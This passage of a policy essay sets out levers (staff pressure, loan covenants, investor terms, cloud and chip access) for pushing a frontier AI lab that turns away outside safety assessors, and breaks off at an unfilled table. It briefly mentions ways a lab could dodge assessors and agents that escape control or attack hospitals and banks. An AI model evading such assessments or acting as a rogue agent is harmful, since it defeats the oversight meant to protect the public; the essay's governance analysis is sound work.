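In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X once a few candidates have done this.

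This is plausible, since a recruiter who loses three candidates for the same reason will probably mention it to management. But it is one executive's account of his own company's influence. Amodei doesn't name a practice, a rival or a date, so nobody can check whether a rival changed because of the candidates or because of its customers. Recruits may also overstate other reasons for joining when their new boss asks, even if pay mattered more.

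Some outside evidence suggests that researchers were moving towards Anthropic. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic was then the smaller company and growing fast, so the prospect of valuable shares could explain much of the difference.

### Google's military contracts

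In 2018, Google's staff won the best-known victory for employee pressure, over the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it then pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

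Google removed the written pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the company to refuse a new deal for classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued in a letter that Google could not monitor how the military used its models on isolated classified networks (summarised in The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*). Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

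Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the different result. Layoffs had made staff easier to ignore, and after Maven the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. In 2018 it had only its own contract to consider, but by 2026 a refusal would have left it and Anthropic almost alone.

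Early in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Nearly a thousand people eventually signed (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI nevertheless announced its own classified deal within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026).

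Staff then protested, some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. A lawyer who compared the contracts for Nolan thought OpenAI's seemed to give some guarantee against mass surveillance that Google's lacked, though OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract. The pressure probably improved the contract, but it did not stop OpenAI from taking the work.

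### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. By 22 November, Altman was back and most of the board had gone. He still runs the company three years later.

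The OpenAI case is the clearest example of employees putting pressure on a lab. Nearly all of them joined, and they made a demand the board could meet in a day. Their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. They also had money at stake in a planned share sale that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

But the employees used this power to defeat the body that was supposed to restrain the chief executive. A holdout lab's staff could likewise protect an executive who refused evaluators, especially if the employees expected inspections to delay a share sale.

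A smaller revolt succeeded in autumn 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes much AI regulation, and had paid half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told staff he had no plans to pay the other $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to trace the pressure on him. The concession was real but easy to make, since it delayed no model and left the first $25 million with the fund.

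### Letters and resignations over safety

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk and to support open criticism. They also asked labs to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

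OpenAI had already conceded part of what the letter asked for. In May, the news site Vox had revealed that departing staff could lose shares they had earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the threat. In October it published its policy on raising concerns. No leading lab appears to have adopted everything the letter asked for, and SB 53 has since made some of it compulsory in California.

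The largest statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Its signers, who included workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026). By August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026).

The statement is hard to call pressure on management. Amodei signed it himself, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Several chief executives endorsed a slowdown in September, but the attack could explain both the statement and their change of tone.

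The list of signers helps show where employees might have influence. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied it on the first day, when it had 1,134 names or anonymous entries. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62, leaving 18 for all other employers combined, including xAI. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was among the signers, yet Meta did not join the Paris Call four months later.

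Individual resignations attract attention but have had little traceable effect. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. He said both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days of the resignation, but he gave other reasons for writing it.

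In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some people thought training of new models should stop. Employees also feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

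That delay is a concrete change in conduct, though nothing published shows that employees caused it or how long it lasted. Some insiders would prefer to keep the strongest models inside the companies. If employees win only that, the danger will shift to the lab's continued use of the models for its own research, which customers and app stores can't influence.

### The law on agreements not to hire

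Anyone may refuse to work for a lab, for any reason, but employers have much less freedom to act together. In the 2000s, several Silicon Valley companies agreed not to approach one another's staff. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, and Google fired the recruiter.

The Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar in 2010, and Lucasfilm soon afterwards, over agreements not to recruit each other's employees. All seven settled without a fine and promised to stop. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action, arguing that the agreements had held down their pay. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. The judge rejected the other four companies' first offer of $324.5 million as too low, and in 2015 they paid $415 million, or roughly $6,500 per employee before legal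 fees.

Those agreements mostly restricted unsolicited approaches. An agreement among labs never to hire from a holdout would go further, and could be a crime. Since 2016 the Justice Department has said it will prosecute companies for agreements not to hire one another's staff, unless they are a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. Under the Sherman Act, an executive can get ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, and a company can be fined $100 million or more.

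US prosecutors have a poor record in criminal cases over agreements not to hire another company's staff. A jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive in 2022, and a judge threw out a case against six people in the aerospace industry in 2023. But no lab should rely on that record, since even a failed prosecution takes years and employees can sue whatever the outcome. In Europe, the Commission fined Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million in 2025 over a cartel that included such an agreement.

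A safety motive would be a weak defence, for the same reasons the engineers lost in 1978. The labs would also punish the wrong people, because a junior programmer at a holdout has no say over whether it admits evaluators.

### Why a blacklist would help the holdout

Suppose a researcher earns $3 million a year at the holdout and would accept a fifth less to work somewhere safer. A compliant developer could hire the researcher for $2.4 million. But if the compliant developers blacklist the holdout's staff and the best remaining offer is $800,000, the researcher will probably stay, and the holdout could even cut the researcher's pay. Blacklisting also makes a threat to resign less credible, because both sides know the researcher has no good alternative. OpenAI's staff could threaten their board with resignation in 2023 because Microsoft was ready to hire them.

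A single lab that blacklisted the holdout's employees on its own would face less legal risk than labs that did so together, but it would still help the holdout by making it harder for those employees to leave. A norm should therefore discourage people from joining or staying without penalising those who leave. Setting a cutoff date also helps, because someone who joined before the holdout refused a safety standard made a different choice from someone who joined afterwards.

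Researchers can promote such a norm by publishing their reasons for turning a lab down. American antitrust law has long exempted employees who organise over their own work, but the exemption doesn't cover their employers. Senior executives should stay out of any joint pledge about a particular lab, because a pledge signed by people who control hiring at different companies may look like an agreement between employers. Plaintiffs have already tried to use the July statement, which doesn't mention hiring, as evidence of a conspiracy.

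### Money, departures and automation

A rich holdout can pay people to ignore a norm. In 2025 the researcher Matt Deitke reportedly turned down about $125 million from Meta, then accepted about $250 million over four years. If a holdout has 200 key researchers who earn an average of $5 million a year, and a norm forces it to pay them 30% more, the added cost is $300 million a year. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic now spends each year on computing for research and development. The norm slows the holdout only if enough of the people it needs refuse to work there at any salary.

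Researchers who refuse to work at a holdout lab may leave it with a less careful staff. If 30 of the lab's 100 senior researchers are worried about safety and half of those resign, the worried share falls from 30% to about 18%, and the next petition is easier to ignore. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When leaving is easy, the members who care most about an organisation's quality tend to go first, and they would have complained most effectively.

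OpenAI has lost critics in this way. It dissolved its team on controlling very powerful AI in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned, and dismantled another group, on mission alignment, in February 2026 (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). In October, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit and called for labs to run like nuclear plants. He reached more people with this argument by leaving, but OpenAI lost someone who could have made it in meetings.

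Staying does not always work either. The Chinese-language article *为什么顶尖的AI研究员,开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司?* (不懂经, 2026) summarises *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Employees complained that leaders listened earnestly and promised change, then did nothing. A worried researcher probably does more good by staying while objections still change decisions and leaving with colleagues once they don't, because a team is harder to replace than one person.

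AI may soon weaken employees' position. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Writing code is only part of research, and automation may for a while make the few people who choose the experiments more important. But a lab that can also automate those choices could keep operating through a walkout that would have stopped it in 2023. Employees therefore have the most influence before AI reaches the stage of development that most worries Amodei.

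A mass resignation could disrupt a lab within days, whereas a norm against joining it may take years to spread. For now, staff could probably put moderate pressure on OpenAI and Google, where hundreds signed the July statement. They could put less on Meta and very little on xAI, where the people most likely to object seem to have already left or never joined.

### Lawful help for employees

A job is the most useful thing a compliant developer can offer a holdout's staff. Researchers often stay because they would forfeit unvested shares by leaving, so the developer could replace some of that value. It should decide this without coordinating with other developers, and tell recruits not to bring any files from the holdout. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle a claim that an engineer had brought Waymo's trade secrets to Uber.

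A researcher who moves from one frontier lab to another may also speed up the second lab. Joining an independent evaluator avoids this, and evaluators badly need staff. Miles Brundage, whose work on auditing was discussed earlier, left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. Foundations could fund one-year fellowships at such organizations for anyone who leaves a lab over safety.

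Employees also need a lawyer before they speak, because a mistake about what is confidential can be ruinous. Nonprofits such as The Signals Network give whistleblowers legal and practical help. A rival lab that wants to contribute should give to a general fund and have no say in the cases, or it may appear to be paying for a competitor's secrets.

The existing legal protection has gaps. SB 53's special protection covers employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains agents may have to rely on more general whistleblower law. A lab can open its internal channel to everyone, including contractors, and promise never to take back earned shares because of criticism. A cloud company or lender could also require the following as part of its safety clause:

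> Any employee or contractor may speak to the assessor in confidence, without telling the company. The company will not punish anyone for doing so, and no employment or exit agreement may forbid it. The assessor may use what it learns to decide what to test, but may not identify the speaker without permission.

OpenAI's current arrangement with Apollo would fail this test, because it restricts whom the assessors can talk to in confidence. An employee's account would help the assessor decide where to look, though it would not prove a breach, and worried employees could help without resigning.

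## Conditions set by investors and lenders

A rich holdout can outbid its critics for staff and computers only while parent companies, shareholders and lenders fund it, and each of them can attach conditions to the money. These conditions can be written as covenants, which are promises in a financing agreement. If the lab breaks a covenant, the investor or lender has a remedy, such as the right to stop lending.

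| Instrument | What it lets the investor do | Remedy if the lab breaks its word |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase agreement | Require promises before investing, and pay in stages | Withhold the next payment, or sue for damages |
| Board seat | See internal information and vote on major decisions | Outvote or replace the managers, with a majority |
| Consent right | Veto listed decisions, such as selling the company | Ask a court to block the decision |
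| Loan covenant | Set rules for the borrower's conduct | Stop lending, charge more or demand early repayment |
| Bond terms | Set a few rules, mostly about debt and payment | Demand early repayment, usually if holders of 25% agree |
| Shareholder vote | Elect directors and pass mostly advisory resolutions | Elect different directors |
| Disclosure duty | Learn about the risks that matter to the share price | Sue over misleading statements |

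An investor has the most influence over a lab just before handing over the money. Someone who buys shares on the stock market signs no agreement with the lab and gets only a right to honest disclosure and, if the shares carry one, a vote. Even a board seat gives an investor less control than it seems to, because directors owe duties to the whole company and can't simply follow the orders of the investor who chose them.

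### A model safety covenant

A lender could reuse the safety standard and the list of assessors from the clauses above. For a loan that the lab draws in stages, the covenant might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

> Every three months, the borrower will give us a public report from an assessor on the agreed list. The report must cover every company in the borrower's group that trains or runs frontier models, and any tenant of the data centre that does so. A certificate from the borrower's own executives is not enough. If the report is late or finds a failure, we will lend nothing more until the borrower corrects the problem. After 30 days, the interest rate rises by one percentage point, and the borrower pays the difference into a fund for independent assessments. After 120 days, and after any appeal, lenders who hold two thirds of the loan may demand repayment.

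The extra interest goes to a fund so that the lenders don't profit from a failure they might otherwise prevent.

Suppose the lab has drawn $6 billion of a $10 billion loan when it turns the assessor away. It loses access to the other $4 billion, and the higher rate costs it $60 million a year. If another bank will lend the $4 billion for half a point more, that adds $20 million a year. A lab that expects compliance to delay a model and cost $1 billion in profit would pay the $80 million instead.

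Demanding the $6 billion back would hurt the lab far more than refusing new loans, but the lenders might not want to do it because their collateral is a half-finished data centre, which is worth much less without its tenant. The threat to stop lending is more believable because carrying it out would cost the lenders little.

A borrower could also comply only on paper. In many data-centre loans, the borrower is a company that exists only to own the building and the chips, and the lab is its tenant. Because that company trains no models, it could keep a promise to train them safely whatever the lab did. The covenant therefore covers tenants and the whole corporate group, and the owner would have to repeat the terms in the lease. A lab could also give the assessor a monitoring policy that its engineers ignore, or schedule its riskiest training between the assessor's visits.

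Better drafting can't stop every evasion. The lenders may waive a breach because they hope to arrange the lab's next bond sale. A lab that finds a less strict lender can repay the loan to escape the covenant, though a fee for repaying during a breach would make this more expensive.

### Who pays for frontier AI at the end of 2026

Anthropic became much less dependent on investors in November. It raised about $91.6 billion before fees from its stock market flotation and another $26 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after costs. Together with the $131 billion it already had, this is about three and a half times the contractual payments due in the year from 30 September.

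SpaceX, xAI's parent, raised $85.7 billion in its IPO in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

OpenAI postponed its initial public offering and has had to raise money from private investors instead. It first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By 7 November it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and expected at most $20 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026). Five days later the total was $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Investors had become more cautious because of the industry's spending and a fall in AI shares. Investors can therefore make a lab settle for less money, but here they were worried about returns rather than safety.

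Sovereign wealth funds have backed several labs at once. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon pay for much of their AI out of profits from other businesses and borrow the rest. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, for which investors had placed orders of about $125 billion. If investors had withdrawn three quarters of those orders over safety, Meta would still have sold all the bonds. The same month it arranged about $27 billion, mostly debt, for a data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl. Banks arranged $38 billion of loans for two data centres that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI.

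Shareholders have little say over most of these companies, whether or not the companies need money.

| Developer | Main source of money | Who controls the votes | Likely effect of investors' conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private investors, and loans to its data-centre suppliers | A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors | Moderate |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders and its own revenue | Its founders, and a trust that elects most directors | Weak for now |
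| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk | Weak |
| Meta | Advertising profits, bonds and data-centre loans | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% | Very weak |
| Google | Profits and bonds | Its two founders, with just over half | Very weak |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Profits and bonds | Nobody | Weak for lenders, moderate for shareholders |

According to SpaceX's prospectus, Musk's class of shares carries ten votes each and the right to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's founders hold one special share with 50.1% of the general vote, but that vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. This structure protects Anthropic's safety practices from shareholders who want faster growth, but if managers abandoned those practices and the trust did nothing, it would protect them from shareholders just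 as well. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Anthropic's largest outside investors have even less say through their shares. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, but their shares are in a class that generally has no vote, which Anthropic created mainly for strategic business partners.

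### Terms that AI investors have set

No frontier lab appears to have accepted a covenant that would cost it money for failing an outside safety assessment. The closest examples are safety arrangements that labs proposed and investors accepted. Anthropic's investors accepted a trust that they don't control. Microsoft agreed in 2019 that its licence to OpenAI's technology would exclude artificial general intelligence, although this limited Microsoft's commercial rights and did not require OpenAI to build anything safely.

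Investors' own conditions have served purposes other than safety. In 2025, SoftBank promised OpenAI up to $40 billion but could halve the amount if OpenAI did not complete a corporate restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI completed it in October. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. AMD's terms show that a frontier lab will accept staged payments with measurable conditions, but they reward the lab for installing computers faster.

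In November 2023, dozens of venture capital firms backed voluntary commitments from the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs, under which they would encourage the start-ups they fund to assess AI risks. The commitments did not require the firms to put anything in a contract.

### The Equator Principles

Banks already write covenants about harm to outsiders when they finance dams, mines and pipelines. Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003, and well over 100 institutions later signed up. Under Principle 8, a borrower promises to obey the host country's environmental and social laws and, for riskier projects, to follow a plan for managing the harm. If the borrower breaks this promise, the bank works with it on a remedy. If the borrower still has not complied after an agreed grace period, the bank may declare a default, according to Open Risk Manual's *Equator Principle 8*. Borrowers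 must also report at least once a year, according to The Art of Service's *Equator Principles (EP4, 2020)*.

This structure is close to that of the AI covenant above, and its weak point has been proof of compliance. BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks, looked for evidence that projects had consulted local people and given them a way to complain. In 16 cases, or 43%, it could find neither. Several banks replied that the arrangements existed, but BankTrack says they could provide no evidence, sometimes citing client confidentiality. Some of the arrangements may well have existed, but the public had no way to tell, which is a good reason for an AI covenant to require a public report. Signatory banks do undergo an independent review, but Equator Principles describes it as a check on their management procedures that uses a sample of deals.

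The measured effects of the Equator Principles are mostly on banks and borrowers, and they do not show that dams and mines did less damage. *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices* (Amiram, Gavious and colleagues) found that loans from the largest American banks that adopted the Principles carried significantly lower interest margins. Borrowers may gain from accepting these covenants, or the banks may attract safer borrowers. An earlier study, *Banking on the equator* (2007), found that adopters were much larger than other banks and that their shareholders did not react badly. It concluded that banks adopted the Principles to signal responsible conduct.

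Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo left the coalition in early 2024, and the signatories dissolved their formal association that year. But a covenant in a signed loan stays in force after the bank leaves the group, unlike the joint targets of the climate alliances.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

Shareholders can also replace the directors. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, began a campaign for four seats on the board. It argued that the company had spent badly and had no serious plan for lower oil demand. ExxonMobil lost $22 billion that year, which gave even investors who didn't care about the climate a reason to consider the campaign. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and several large pension funds backed some or all of the nominees, and three of them won seats in May 2021.

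The new directors had 3 of 12 seats. In January 2022 ExxonMobil said it aimed to bring emissions from its own operations to net zero by 2050. That target excludes the much larger emissions from customers who burn its fuel. The next year it agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. The campaign changed the board within six months, but it is hard to see much change in the company's main business.

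Even a good shareholder campaign at Meta would fail if Zuckerberg, who controls the company, voted against it. Microsoft and Amazon are better targets because they have no controlling shareholder. Amazon signed neither of the autumn's declarations, so a campaign could begin with a resolution asking its board to explain why. At Apple's 2024 annual meeting, 37.5% of the votes supported a union federation's request for a report on the company's use of AI, although Apple opposed it. Such votes aren't binding, but directors who expect to stand for re-election usually notice them.

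### Why selling the shares changes little

Investors who give up on changing a company can sell their shares. By 2023, institutions with about $40 trillion of assets had announced some kind of fossil fuel divestment, though only a small part of that money had ever been in fossil fuels. Selling shares transfers them to another investor and takes no cash from the company. It affects the company only if the new owners behave differently or if the share price falls far enough to make new capital more expensive.

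Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that selling a company's shares out of concern for the public is unlikely to increase shareholder pressure on the company or lower its share price much. The sellers probably care more about the public than the buyers do, so the company loses its most critical shareholders. Shares in a large group of "dirty" companies rise and fall with the rest of the market, so other investors need only a slightly higher return to hold more of them.

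A simplified textbook version of the calculation shows why the effect is so small:

rise in required return = a × d × v × (1 − r²) × s ÷ (1 − s)

Here *s* is the share of wealth held by investors who refuse to own dirty companies, and *d* is those companies' share of the market. The remaining investors have to hold all the dirty shares, so each holds more than before. The extra risk depends on the variance of dirty shares' returns (*v*) and their correlation with clean shares' returns (*r*), while *a* measures how much investors dislike risk. If *r* were 1, dirty shares would be perfect substitutes for clean ones and the effect would be zero.

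With a = 2.3, d = 0.25, a standard deviation of 18% (so v = 0.0324) and r = 0.93, the required return rises by about 0.5 basis points (0.005 percentage points) if 2% of investors divest, and by one percentage point if 80% do. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate a rise of 0.44 basis points when less than 2% of American stock market wealth divests, which would add $440,000 a year to the cost of raising $10 billion in new capital. They calculate that more than 80% of the market would have to divest to have a significant effect.

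A single AI lab is smaller than a quarter of the stock market, and its shares are a poorer substitute for others. For a lab that makes up 2% of the market, with a standard deviation of 50% and a correlation of 0.6, the same formula gives about 1.5 basis points if 2% of investors divest. This is still far too little to change a decision about training.

Berk and van Binsbergen also checked whether share prices changed when companies entered or left a well-known social index, and found little effect. This test is weaker evidence than the theory. The largest fund tracking the index held only $12 billion in a market worth about $50 trillion, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so one would expect a tiny effect even if divestment worked well on a larger scale.

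### When lenders do have an effect

Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied banks that restricted lending to coal companies. They compared companies by how much they had relied on those banks before the restrictions began. A rise of one standard deviation in this exposure cut a company's annual debt issuance by 20%. They found little sign that the companies replaced the money, and the more exposed owners were more likely to close power plants. They first estimated the reduction in emissions at one gigaton of carbon dioxide equivalent over 2015 to 2021. The journal version puts it at 0.62 gigaton, which is still a large effect for a private policy.

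These findings are compatible with Berk and van Binsbergen's. Anyone can buy a listed share, but a bank spends years learning about a coal company's business before lending to it, and a new bank has to start again. The banks with exit policies had also supplied about 60% of the coal industry's debt. Only a few banks withdrew in an American campaign against lending to certain disfavoured businesses, and another study that Green and Vallee discuss found that the borrowers fully replaced the loans.

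Data-centre loans resemble coal loans in some ways. The projects cost billions and need funding before they earn revenue, and lenders must understand the building, the power supply and the tenant. Banks that refused to finance a holdout's data centres could therefore delay it more than shareholders who sold. But coal was already unfashionable when banks stopped financing it, whereas lenders have competed to finance AI. Recent caution towards OpenAI makes a lender's conditions more believable than a year ago, at least for that lab. Meta, however, could replace a project loan with bonds or its own profits.

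A higher cost of capital could also make a lab less safe. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that polluting companies tend to pollute more when their cost of capital rises, probably because a company short of cash puts off costly improvements. A lab short of cash might likewise cut its monitoring team before its training budget. When a lab breaches its loan conditions, the lender should therefore keep financing security repairs and withhold only the money for expansion.

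### What a compliant developer can do

A compliant developer can put a safety covenant in its next loan or bond. If it already admits evaluators and publishes their reports, the covenant adds little to its obligations, and other lenders can reuse the tested wording. The developer may also get a lower interest rate. In 2017 a group of banks lent Philips €1 billion at a rate that depended partly on an outside firm's rating of the company's sustainability. An AI lab's rate could similarly fall slightly after each satisfactory safety assessment. Anthropic hardly needs a loan at the moment, but that gives it room to accept terms that a poorer lab would fear.

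An AI developer can ask investors that fund several labs to offer every lab the same terms. It should ask for equal treatment, and the investor shouldn't pass promises from one lab to another, as Toys "R" Us did between toy makers. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with the other labs, so it is the wrong investor to ask.

Developers can also make their disclosures easier to compare. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. An investor can learn from such warnings that something might go wrong, but can't use them to rank one lab against another. An annual table would be more useful if it showed how many assessors had continuing access, how many of their requests the lab refused, how many findings it removed from their reports, how often it lost control of an agent and how long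 each repair took. Labs could develop the format through an open standards body and then each publish their own figures.

Going public helps here, because listed companies have to disclose material risks and shareholders can sue if the disclosures mislead them. OpenAI's decision to delay going public may have reduced the commercial pressure on it, but it also delayed this scrutiny. Delaware law also lets shareholders who own at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation like Anthropic sue to make the directors balance profit against the company's stated public purpose. Courts have had little chance to say what that balance requires, and xAI reportedly gave up its public benefit status in 2024.

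### Investors with stakes in several labs

A developer shouldn't ask its investors not to fund the holdout. Such a request could lead to an antitrust claim, and it would remove the shared investors who could otherwise apply one standard to several labs. During its $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, OpenAI reportedly asked investors not to back five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. Sam Altman later said the restriction was narrower, and that investors who took active stakes in a competitor would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information. That rule is easier to justify because an investor could pass the information to the competitor.

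An index fund may own part of every listed lab as well as the hospitals, banks and cloud companies that a rogue agent might attack, so it bears some of the harm that a single lab's owners can ignore. It therefore has more reason than most investors to want labs to spend money on safety. But a common owner may also profit if its companies compete less, as Texas accused BlackRock of doing over coal. A fund that pressed several labs to train more slowly would invite the same accusation, while a request that each lab get an independent assessment would be easier to defend. In 2025 American securities regulators made such pressure harder to apply by saying that an investor with more than 5% of a company's shares might have to file fuller disclosures if it made its votes conditional on a change of policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they studied the guidance.

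Investors who want consistent information from several labs should get it from published assessments, because they usually can't put one trusted person on two labs' boards. Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally forbids anyone to be a director or officer of two sizeable competing corporations. Eric Schmidt of Google left Apple's board in 2009 while the FTC was investigating the overlap. Microsoft gave up even its non-voting seat at OpenAI's board meetings in July 2024, as regulators examined the partnership.

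Most investors also expect to make money from faster progress. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to the public might lead some of them to pay less for its shares. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it won't slow down alone. Someone who bought shares at $83 on that understanding has a financial reason to oppose a covenant that could delay the next model.

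## Choosing and combining the levers

Anyone who wants to press a holdout should start with what that lab can't operate without. A lab that doesn't need its investors may still need a cloud company, and one that owns its computers still needs people to run them.

The table separates chips from cloud capacity because a chip maker's refusal takes much longer to work than a cloud provider's. The last column applies when each lever holder decides alone. An agreement between holders would raise the risk in every row.

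| Lever | Labs that depend on it | Effect on training | How easily a lab replaces it | Time to effect | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Few, mostly through their customers | Almost none | Easily, if it is rich | Up to a year, at renewal | Low |
| Cloud capacity | Labs that rent, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Strong | With difficulty while capacity is scarce | Days with a safety clause, otherwise at the next contract | Low with a clause, higher if the supplier is a rival |
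| Chips | Nearly all | Strong but gradual | Partly | A year or more | Moderate for a dominant seller |
| Model access | Labs behind the frontier | Small | Easily | Days | Low |
| Purchasing | Labs that sell mainly to businesses | Indirect, through revenue | Partly | Four months to a year | Low |
| App stores | Labs with large consumer apps | Indirect, through revenue | Partly, through the web | Days once a rule exists | Moderate |
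| Labour | All | Strong if key researchers leave | With difficulty | Days for a walkout, years for a norm | Low for employees |
| Finance | OpenAI and start-ups | Indirect | Easily, if it is rich | At the next loan or funding round | Low |

Only cloud companies and researchers could stop a training run within days. A cloud company would need a contract that allows this, and the big cloud companies' published terms don't.

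Much of the delay comes before any dispute. A bank may take a year to get a safety clause into its software contracts, but after that it can act as soon as a lab's report lapses. So the most useful thing lever holders can do now is add these clauses to their contracts, preferably before anyone knows which lab will fail. Labs will probably object less then, since most expect to pass.

The table leaves out what a lever's holder would lose by refusing. That loss tends to be largest where the refusal would hurt the lab most, as with Oracle and OpenAI.

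### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose a lab compares what it gains by refusing a standard with what the refusal is likely to cost. It keeps refusing as long as

gain from refusing > sum over all levers of (p × L × u × d)

Here *p* is the probability that someone notices the violation and the holder uses the lever. *L* is what the lab would lose if it could replace nothing, and *u* is the share it can't replace. The last term, *d*, reduces the loss for delay. If the lab looks two years ahead and a lever takes *t* months to work, d = (24 − t) ÷ 24, so a lever that takes a year counts half as much as one that works immediately.

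Economists who study international sanctions use a similar rule. According to van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk's *Why do sanctions need time to work?*, a target will eventually comply if the unavoidable part of the damage, which corresponds to L × u, exceeds what it gains from misconduct. The probability term has a precedent in *To regulate or not* (2019), which models an AI race where developers that cut corners may be found out in any round and then earn nothing for that round.

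### Three hypothetical holdouts

The first holdout is a rich American company with its own data centres and a popular phone app. Complying would delay its next models by four weeks, which it expects to cost $2 billion. The second is a start-up that rents its computers, has to raise money within a year, and would gain $300 million by refusing. The third is a foreign lab that gives away open-weight models, earns a little from hosting them, and would gain $200 million by refusing.

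All the figures are invented. They cover only the levers most likely to matter to each lab.

| Holdout | Lever | Chance of use (p) | Loss without substitutes (L) | Share it can't replace (u) | Delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
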